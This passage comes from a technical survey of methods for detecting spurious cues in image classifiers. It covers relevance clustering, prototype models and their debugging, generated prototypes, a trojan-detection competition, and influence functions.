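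Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the cue by padding the test images in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, and a plain sky-blue strip lowered it less than a strip of random colour. On the roughly 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. This test is better evidence than the edited horse photographs because it covers the whole test set and changes only the padding. The effect seems modest, though, since they note that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes.

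### Prototypes of how a model decides

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it can't match a cue that appears in different places in two maps. For example, it split the horse tag into two groups, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the network's internal features instead of regions of the image. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), combines attribution with prototypes.

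PCX runs LRP backwards from the class score to one of the network's inner layers, where each channel detects some pattern, such as feathers or water. It sums each channel's relevance over all positions in the image, then scales the sums so that their absolute values add up to 1. The resulting list $\nu$ shows how much each pattern contributed to the prediction.

It then fits a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the lists from all the training images of a class $k$:

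$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

Each Gaussian has a centre $\mu_i$, a spread $\Sigma_i$ and a weight $\lambda_i$. The centre is a prototype, which in PCX means a typical way of reaching the decision. Dreyer and colleagues visualise each prototype by showing the training images closest to it.

The log-likelihood $\log p^k(\nu)$ measures how typical a new prediction is, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which patterns the prediction uses more or less than usual. In one example, a flamingo prediction relied more than usual on water and less on the colour red.

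A prediction can have a high likelihood because it is typical, even if it relies on a spurious cue. In an invented example, the box contributes 0.8 on average to most "carton" predictions and cats contribute 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and other patterns make up the rest. In a photograph of a cat in a carton, the box contributes 0.45 and the cat 0.35. With a single prototype for ordinary cartons, the log-likelihood is about 2.8 for a typical carton and −9.5 for the cat photograph, so PCX would flag the photograph as unusual. If a tenth of the training images show cats in cartons, a second prototype might form at 0.4 for the box and 0.4 for the cat. The cat photograph would then score 0.2, close to the 2.7 of a typical carton, although the network relies on the cat as much as before. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before using the likelihood to check new predictions.

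### What the prototypes showed

Dreyer and colleagues found such a group of images with cats in ImageNet's "carton" class. These images formed a cluster of outliers when the class had one prototype and got their own prototype when it had eight. The "bucket" class also had a prototype with cats. Other prototypes relied on dogs for "tennis ball" and on fences for "white wolf".

The most characteristic pattern of the "carton" class was a grey watermark in Chinese covering the whole image. For "Windsor tie", some prototypes relied on blur, because many of the training images were low-resolution. This explained why the network later mislabelled a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as "Windsor tie" and why PCX did not flag it as unusual. Ordinary attribution maps would probably not have shown the blur.

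The prototypes also revealed labelling errors, such as tigers in the "tiger cat" class and buses in "passenger car", a class for railway carriages. Relevance scores are the only evidence that the network uses the cats, fences and watermarks, so these cues still need testing on edited images.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured how well the prototypes separate different kinds of prediction. They fitted one prototype to each of eight similar animal classes at a time, such as eight terriers. They then tested whether new images matched the prototype of the right class (chance is 12.5%) and whether the likelihood could identify images from other classes of the same family.

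| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, using relevance | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Right class, using average activation | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| AUC for other classes, using relevance | 0.709 | 0.788 | 0.828 |
| AUC for other classes, using average activation | 0.558 | 0.608 | 0.602 |

Activation measures how strongly a pattern is present, while relevance measures how much it contributed to the class score. The table is good evidence for using relevance to group predictions. But it doesn't show how often PCX finds a spurious cue, because the groups in this test were different breeds or species, not images of one class with and without a cue.

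### Two searches of ImageNet

Two other projects searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) used single internal features, and Neuhaus and colleagues used combinations of features. Both teams worked with an adversarially trained network, which is trained on images altered to mislead it. Such networks usually produce heatmaps that are easier to interpret.

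In the networks they used, the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the features $\phi_j(x)$ in the layer before it:

$$S_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k.$$

Wang and colleagues selected the five features with the largest average contribution $w_{kj}\phi_j$ to each class. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the 128 combinations of contributions that vary most between images of the same class. They generated an image to maximise each combination, then kept the ten combinations whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.

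These choices lead to different rankings. Suppose a bird feeder adds 4 points to the score for "hummingbird" in 15% of the photographs and nothing in the rest, while foliage adds 1 point in every photograph. The feeder adds 0.6 points on average, so it ranks below the foliage in the first method. It ranks higher in the second because the variance of its contribution is about 2, while the foliage's is zero.

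| | Wang and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 features per class | 10 combinations per class |
| What people saw | 5 training images, with heatmaps and versions altered to exaggerate the feature | 5 training images and a generated image, with heatmaps |
| Who judged | 5 crowdworkers per feature | 1 machine-learning researcher, then a second person |
| Spurious | 630 of 5,000, in 357 classes | 322 of 10,000, in 230 classes |

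Wang and colleagues took the labels for 232 classes from earlier work and hired 137 crowdworkers to label the other 768. A feature counted as spurious if most of the workers who saw it placed it in the background or on a separate object. In a further study, workers confirmed that the heatmaps for 95% of the 5,000 features highlight the same thing across the 20% of images in the class with the strongest response.

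The researcher who labelled the combinations for Neuhaus and colleagues took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked only these 337 and removed 15. This check would have caught false alarms but not cues that the first person missed.

Each team examined only a few candidates per class from one network, so the totals are not estimates of how many ImageNet classes have a spurious cue. Neuhaus and colleagues also looked only for cues that were harmful in their strict sense, while Wang and colleagues counted any important feature that is not part of the object.

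### How much accuracy suffers

To measure the harm, Wang and colleagues ranked the images in each class by "spuriosity", the average strength of the class's spurious features:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ to image $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that response over the class. For otters, the ranking places images with a lot of water first and images of otters on land last, so it can also help an investigator find exceptions to a cue.

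Wang and colleagues tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of the 357 classes. Every model did worse on the lowest-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. Models also tended to have larger gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models. The researchers conclude that these biases depend more on the training data than on how a model learns from them. The similarity between models also supports using one network to find cues that affect others, though a correlation of 0.69 allows many exceptions.

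As with the chest drains, the comparison is between different images, so the cue may not explain the whole gap. The images without the cue could also be easier in other ways. The highest-ranked lighter images show flames in the dark, and Wang and colleagues point out that the lighters in the lowest-ranked images are much easier to see.

In 15.7% of the classes, the models did better without the cue. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54 points lower on the images where the cue, the body of a car, was strongest. The models probably labelled these images as one of ImageNet's many types of car, which may be reasonable. In the five classes where accuracy fell most with the cue, 80% of the images ranked highest for the cue contained more than one labelled object, compared with 8% of those ranked lowest. The apparent errors therefore partly reflect ImageNet's rule of one label per image.

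Neuhaus and colleagues tested for false positives by collecting real photographs that showed a spurious cue but not the object, as they did with the bird feeders. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of graffiti "freight car", pictures of eucalyptus leaves "koala" and pictures of water jets "fireboat". Others can use the collection, Spurious ImageNet, to run the same test on any ImageNet classifier.

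Neuhaus and colleagues also propose subtracting the positive contributions of the spurious combinations from the class score. They report that this reduces reliance on the cues with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

Developers can apply the method of Wang and colleagues to a smaller dataset without doing adversarial training themselves. They take the features of an existing adversarially trained network and fit only a new final layer, which takes minutes. This revealed that suits and ties were a cue for "male" in UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and that skin colour was a cue for hair colour in Celeb-A, a set of celebrity portraits. A simple classifier built on those features would use these cues, but developers still have to check whether their own classifier does.

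### Concept circuits

More recent work looks for cues in the connections between internal features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) studied vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. The researchers trained a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using features that are mostly inactive, with only a few active at a time. These features, which they call concepts, tend to be easier to interpret than the transformer's own.

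The transcoder's weights show how strongly concept $s$ in one layer feeds concept $t$ in a later one. Chen and colleagues multiply this weight $w_{s\to t}$ by how often the two concepts are active together:

$$\hat w_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \cdot w_{s\to t}.$$

A weight of 2 between concepts that are both active in 0.1% of cases becomes 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 between concepts that are both active in 10% of cases becomes 0.05. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of concepts for the whole model a global concept circuit. They look for shortcuts without labels for the cues, by comparing the strength of connections with how often the concepts occur together.

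To check whether the circuits reflect the model, they replaced the activations of the ten most important concepts for a class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained on labelled images, and from 76% to 62% for DINO, which trains without labels. Replacing random concepts changed accuracy by at most six points.

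This experiment shows that the concepts matter to the predictions, but many of them may be legitimate, such as the wheels of a school bus. Chen and colleagues also report an 11.0% improvement over earlier methods on Waterbirds, but that figure measures how well they can remove a known cue rather than discover a new one.

They say their work is, to their knowledge, the first that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Whether that is true depends on what counts as domain knowledge. SpRAy found the aeroplane borders without anyone specifying what to look for, though a person had to recognise what the group of maps had in common. Concept circuits also require someone to look at the images that activate a concept most strongly and work out what it represents.

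### What people still have to judge

Software can compute the maps, group them, rank the classes and sort the images. People have to name what a group has in common and decide whether it is a legitimate part of the task, and they often disagree. Five crowdworkers looked at a feature for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Three thought it showed the mountain or other background and two thought it showed the animal, so the feature counts as spurious by majority vote.

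Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to automate this judgment. One is to outline the object with a segmentation model and flag any feature whose heatmap lies mostly outside the outline. This would probably work for the otter's water, but it could miss the watermark on the cartons, which covers both the object and the background. The other is to list possible cues and use a model such as CLIP to rank the images by how well they match each description. If accuracy is about the same at both ends of the ranking, the investigator can drop that cue. However, this method can only find cues that someone thought to list.

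### Cues that grouping can miss

A cue that appears in nearly every image of a class may not form a separate group, because too few images lack it. In almost all the PASCAL VOC boat images, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It treated boats below the horizon as evidence against "boat", because they hid the water. SpRAy ranked the class second for closer inspection, but the maps formed only one or two small groups, loosely connected to the rest. This may be why Delzer and Bender had trouble with cues that have very few exceptions.

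Averages are better for finding such cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues' average map for "boat" highlighted the bottom of the image. They also compared the average relevance per pixel outside and inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the boxes}}.$$

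This ratio was especially high for boats. Unlike the share of attribution outside the object, it accounts for the object's size, but it requires bounding boxes and misses cues on the object. In PCX, a cue that most images in a class share should appear in the main prototype, as the watermark on the cartons did. An investigator therefore needs to examine the largest group as carefully as the small ones.

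Very rare cues can also go unnoticed. In SpRAy, each map must link to $k$ others, so a cue that affects $k$ or fewer images can't form a completely separate group. For an ImageNet class with 1,300 images, $k$ is about seven. PCX needs many more images per group if it estimates a full covariance matrix for each Gaussian. In a layer with 512 channels, each matrix has 131,328 distinct variances and covariances, but splitting the class among eight prototypes leaves only about 160 images for each. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable with few images.

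The number of groups also depends partly on the user's choice. In PCX, the user sets it in advance. With one prototype, the user finds the cats in cartons only by examining the outliers. More prototypes separate more kinds of prediction, but they also vary more when PCX runs on different subsets of the data. In SpRAy, a jump in the eigenvalues suggests the number of groups, but when groups overlap there may be no clear jump, and the user has to decide.

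Many groups have nothing to do with spurious cues. PCX separated eagles in flight from sitting eagles and close-ups of eagles' heads, which reflects pose and distance. It also separated hens by colour, which is real variation within the class. But when it separated fireboats that were spraying water from those that were not, the difference was a spurious cue, because water jets made four classifiers label pictures without boats "fireboat".

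## Prototypes that come from the model: learned image parts and generated images

PCX extracts prototypes from a network after training, and investigators then have to test how well the prototypes describe its decisions. Investigators can instead build a classifier that can decide only by comparing images with prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). Its part prototypes are patches of training images, such as the head or wing of a bird. The network uses them in every prediction, unlike prototypes selected from a dataset.

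### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a benchmark of photographs of 200 bird species. The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each containing a list of features (128, 256 or 512 numbers). Each prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length.
2. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance to every cell $z$.
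3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest one:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

4. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of these similarities, $S_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,g_j$.

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. A prototype therefore contributes much only if some cell matches it closely.

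A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. Both similarities have a weight of 1, so together they add 10.9 points to the species' score. Each species has ten prototypes, so an investigator can read a prediction as a list of ten contributions per species.

### Training and projection

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with each prototype's weight fixed at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss penalises wrong predictions, training images with no cell close to any prototype of their own class, and training images with a cell close to a prototype of another class.

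At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no image attached. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training image of its class, so the software can display the matching patch. The third stage refits the weights $w_{kj}$, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero.

Projection changes the prototypes, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, however, the gap must be at least $20\log 2$, or about 13.9, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one between the two classes. Because the guarantee covers only extremely confident predictions, measuring accuracy again after projection is more useful.

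ProtoPNet was built on each of six ordinary networks. Its accuracy was higher than the original network's in two cases and at most 3.5 percentage points lower in the others. Those tests used photographs cropped to the bird, which removes much of the background. Three ProtoPNets trained on full photographs scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, about four to six points lower than with cropped ones.

### A cue among the prototypes

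If a ProtoPNet relies on a local cue such as grass, the cue should appear as a prototype. Suppose a network has three prototypes for "cow" and three for "camel", all with a weight of 1. For a cow on a beach, it might compute these invented similarities:

| Class | Animal prototypes | Background prototype | Score | Score without background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Head 3.0, legs 2.0 | Grass 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
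| Camel | Hump 0.3, legs 1.5 | Sand 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

The network labels the cow "camel", and removing the grass and sand prototypes corrects the error. An investigator could also have noticed both prototypes before the network made any mistake. Looking at each of the bird classifier's 2,000 prototypes for five seconds would take less than three hours.

Part of this work can be automated. If the training patches closest to a prototype come from several classes, the prototype usually shows background, and Chen and colleagues' software can prune it. But this rule only removes background that many classes share. If grass appears almost only with cows, the patches closest to the grass prototype will all come from cow photographs, and the software will keep it. Training even encourages such prototypes, because the loss is lower when prototypes are far from images of other classes. So someone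 still has to look for these class-specific cues, which are the most likely to mislead the network.

### Removing prototypes without retraining

The simplest way to remove a prototype is to set its weights to zero, but this can lower accuracy because the other weights no longer suit the model. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proto-RSet, which finds new weights within seconds. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Proto-RSet keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and varies only the final layer's weights $w$.

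Let $w^*$ be the best weights, $\ell^*$ their loss on the training set and $\theta$ the highest loss that the user will accept. Near $w^*$, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the acceptable weights satisfy

$$\ell^* + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These weights form an ellipsoid. To remove prototype $j$, the software keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$. If there is no such part, it tells the user that removing the prototype would cost too much accuracy.

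Suppose a model has two grass prototypes, each with a weight of 1. Its loss is 1.00, and the highest acceptable loss is 1.10. Setting one weight to zero might raise the loss to 1.25. But if the two prototypes nearly always respond together, raising the other weight to 1.9 could bring the loss back down to 1.05, which is within the limit. These figures follow from the formula with $H_{11}=H_{22}=0.5$ and $H_{12}=0.45$. The model would still rely on grass as much as before, so the user has to find and remove both prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

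To test Proto-RSet, researchers added coloured squares to the training images for 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species, such as orange for the Rhinoceros Auklet. Each square was a fifth of the image's width and height and was placed at random. From many trained networks, the researchers chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, because the gap suggested that it relied heavily on the squares.

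They then asked online participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 people who finished, they kept the results of 31. They excluded anyone who found two or fewer of the 27 most obvious prototypes, or who removed more than two prototypes from images without squares. On average, the remaining participants took 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing, and removed 80.8 of the 1,509 prototypes.

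The researchers also removed the same prototypes with three other methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 points |
| Refit the final layer with a penalty on the unwanted weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| Retrain the network with ProtoPDebug, an earlier method | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

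Donnelly and colleagues emphasise that Proto-RSet was about fifty times faster than ProtoPDebug, whose results also varied widely (a standard deviation of 10.4 points). Refitting the final layer with a penalty gave almost the same accuracy as Proto-RSet but took four times as long. The penalty also does not force the weights of unwanted prototypes to zero, so the model may keep using them.

The validation images contained no squares, so the change of −0.5 points shows only how much the removal harmed performance on images without them. To measure the benefit, one could paste the auklet's orange square onto images of other birds and count how many the network labels "Rhinoceros Auklet" before and after the removal. The participants also knew to look for coloured squares, so the study tests whether people can remove a known cue but not whether they can discover one.

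In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found that 10 of a network's 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet did not allow them to remove the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present this refusal as a useful warning, but it shows only that the prototype helps to predict the labels in this dataset, which a spurious cue would also do. A hospital that found a ruler or a pen mark in such a prototype should not keep the prototype because of the warning. It would have to collect different data or retrain the network.

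### Retraining after removal

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why removal may not be enough. The remaining prototypes may carry some of the same information, as with the second grass prototype, or the network may have relied so heavily on the cue that it never learned the features it needs.

The CBDebug method was tested on PIP-Net, a 2023 successor to ProtoPNet. PIP-Net lets several classes share a prototype, whereas ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one class in advance. PIP-Net is also trained to match two altered copies of an image to the same prototypes, which should bring its measure of similarity closer to human judgment.

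CBDebug starts from a list of prototypes that an expert has marked as unwanted. It records how strongly each training image activates them, then gives more weight to images that break the link between those activations and the labels. To find the weights, it makes a second copy of the list of activations and labels and shuffles the labels. A small classifier learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. If it gives pair $i$ a probability $\eta_i$ of being shuffled, the image's weight is

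$$u_i=\frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$

Suppose a dataset is half cows and half camels, with 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels on grass. Cows on grass make up 47.5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of about 0.53 (25/47.5). Cows off grass make up 2.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 10. After weighting, grass no longer predicts the label.

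With such large weights, a few unusual images can dominate training, which makes it unstable and might encourage the network to memorise them. CBDebug therefore also alters the common images by mixing in other pictures that show the unwanted features. For example, it adds a picture of bamboo to a photograph of a water bird on water, so that land features appear with water birds too. Finally, it retrains the network on the altered, weighted images.

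Enouen and Galhotra report that CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model. This was the largest gain across tests on PIP-Net and a model that describes images with words, so the typical gain is smaller. They also note that an expert must keep or remove a prototype for the whole task. This is a drawback when classes share prototypes. For example, water may be a spurious cue for "fireboat" but a legitimate feature of "lake".

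### Does the patch show what the network compared?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but experiments are needed to test whether a prototype represents what its patch appears to show.

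Two patches can be close in the network's features without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues raised this objection to ProtoPNet in 2021 and reported that even JPEG compression artefacts could distort its comparisons. ProtoPNet's training loss does not require distances between features to match human judgment. The network might match two birds' heads because both photographs are blurred or have the same colour cast, and an investigator who saw only the two heads would think the prediction was sound.

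*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes measuring how much properties such as colour, shape and texture matter to each prototype. For example, if removing the colour from a photograph lowers its similarity to a head prototype from 6 to 1, the prototype mostly represents colour. Training on altered copies of images, as PIP-Net does, also helps, but it only makes the network less sensitive to the kinds of alteration that the developers chose.

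ProtoPNet may also highlight the wrong patch. To display a prototype, it enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest values. In a 224 × 224 image, the box must contain at least 2,509 pixels, so it can't isolate a 400-pixel tag. Each cell in the grid can depend on a much larger area than the block of pixels beneath it, because every convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring cells.

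*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) tested the patches of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In deletion tests, SmoothGrad and PRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for prototypes, identified the important pixels more faithfully than the models' own patches. The paper also used outlines of the birds to measure how much of each patch lay on the bird. The imprecise patches made the models seem to rely on the background more than they did, which the paper calls "a false sense of bias".

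An investigator who relied on such patches might remove useful prototypes. The reverse error also seems possible, where the box is on the bird but the similarity came from the branch beside it. It is therefore worth making an attribution map of a prototype's similarity $g_j$, in the same way as for a class score, before removing the prototype.

Learned prototypes explain only the network that contains them. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier could train a ProtoPNet on the same images and might find a suspicious tag, but it would still have to test whether its own classifier relies on that tag.

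### Generating a prototype from noise

Generated prototypes work with any classifier whose gradients are available. The software starts with an image $x$ of random noise and repeatedly changes it to increase the score for class $k$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x\big(S_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, such as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), the result usually looks like noise even when the network gives it a very high score, for the same reason that adversarial examples can cause misclassification through invisible changes. Many programs also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes can keep raising the score.

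Strong penalties make the image easier to recognise, but they can also produce plausible details that do not come from the network. To reduce this risk, Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation uses only weak penalties (described in Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). It generates several images at once and rewards differences between them, since a single image might show a cow's head and leave out the grass.

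Generating images this way needs no dataset, so it can reveal a cue that is missing from the available images. Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that learned to rely on another hospital's tag. The buyer's own X-rays don't have the tag, so no selection of them would show it, and neither would most attribution maps, but a generated image might. However, a generated image shows what can raise the score, not what usually does, and it may contain a pattern that never occurs in a real photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore followed up their generated image of a bird feeder with real photographs of feeders.

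### Finding planted triggers

The 2024 competition tested whether such images help people find hidden cues. The organisers used an ImageNet classifier with planted "trojans", which are triggers that make it give a particular wrong label. For example, a smiley emoji pasted onto an image made the classifier label the image "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Of the 12 announced triggers, four were small pasted pictures, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were real objects, such as a fork.

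For each trigger, entrants submitted ten images or captions produced by their method. One hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had scored 49%. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it.

Separately, entrants tried to identify four secret triggers themselves: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results.

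| Entry | What it produces | Place with the 100 people | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and others) | Patches from an image generator | 1st, above 49% | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD (Moore and others) | Generated patches with captions | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Words | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Generated prototypes | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Guesses for the secret triggers only | Not ranked | 1 of 4 |

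Prototype Generation is the only entry that simply generates images of a class, and it came last of the four ranked entries. Tagade and Rumbelow explain that maximising the class score mostly brings out the natural features of the class and hides weaker ones such as triggers. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the problem remained. They warn that the method may be hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

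RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD avoid this problem by penalising patches that resemble the target class. RFLA-Gen2 adjusts an existing image generator until its patches make the classifier give the target label when pasted onto other photographs. FEUD first optimises a patch directly, then uses one model to describe it in words and another to redraw it from the description.

The descriptions that Moore and Shriver published with FEUD's code were close to the actual triggers for the clownfish, the green star and the fork. For the jaguar style, which made the classifier predict "vizsla" (a dog breed), the text described a dog standing in grass. FEUD apparently recovered the class instead of the trigger, despite the penalty. Shriver calls the work "still very experimental" in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*.

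TextCAVs tests words instead of generating images. It uses CLIP to translate a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the classifier's features, then measures how much the class score rises in that direction. TextCAVs found all four secret triggers, and *TextCAVs* (2024) concludes from this that the method could help people debug a model interactively, since they can test any word they think of.

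Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find pasted pictures and real objects, but that styles are still hard to find. They consider finding trojans only a basic sanity check, because some faults in real networks don't resemble them. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than a real search, where people have no list that contains the right answer.

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs also had the advantage that they could compare the classifier with a network that had no planted triggers. Someone examining an ordinary classifier has no such clean copy. They could use a network trained on other data, but the comparison would miss any cue common to both datasets, such as grass behind cows.

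## Confirming a suspected cue

A bird feeder in a generated image or a tag in a group of heatmaps is only a reason to suspect a cue. To confirm it, an investigator can trace predictions back to the training images from which the network learned the cue, even if the cue is missing from the test image. The investigator can also add the cue to new images, or remove it, and measure how the predictions change. This is stronger evidence because it measures how much the network relies on the cue.

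### Influence functions

Retraining a network without one training image shows how that image affects any prediction, but it takes a separate training run for every image. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics that takes less computation.

Suppose training minimises the average loss $L$ over $n$ images and has reached the best weights $\hat\theta$. If a training image $z$ counts slightly more, the best weights move in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient describes how the image pulls on the weights, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for how much the other images resist. Removing $z$ therefore changes the loss on a test image by about

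$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

If the result is positive, the loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ helped the network to classify the test image.

For a network with $p$ weights, computing and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. ResNet-18, a small standard network, has about 11 million weights, so $H$ would have about $1.2\times10^{14}$ entries and take up roughly 480 terabytes. Koh and Liang instead estimate $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})$ without building $H$. They use $t$ small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient, and average the results of $r$ repetitions. They can reuse this estimate for every training image, which reduces the total to about $np+rtp$ operations.

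The estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network that had 2,616 weights and had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

Koh and Liang also used influence to trace a spurious cue in patient records rather than images. They trained a linear model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the reason obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children. But when they computed influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the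 training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

### Where influence estimates are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time and continued training from the existing weights. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual influence for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

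| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

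Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so its standard error is about 0.16 and small differences could be noise. But the overall decline from small networks to deep ones is clear. In a simple network that classifies irises from a few measurements, widening the layers from 8 units to 50 also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56.

The effect of weight decay was less consistent. Training without it lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 for the iris network, but for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it raised the correlation for the highest-loss test image from 0.42 to 0.69.

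On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes over all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. The cause of the fragility was still unclear, so *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures used in such comparisons.

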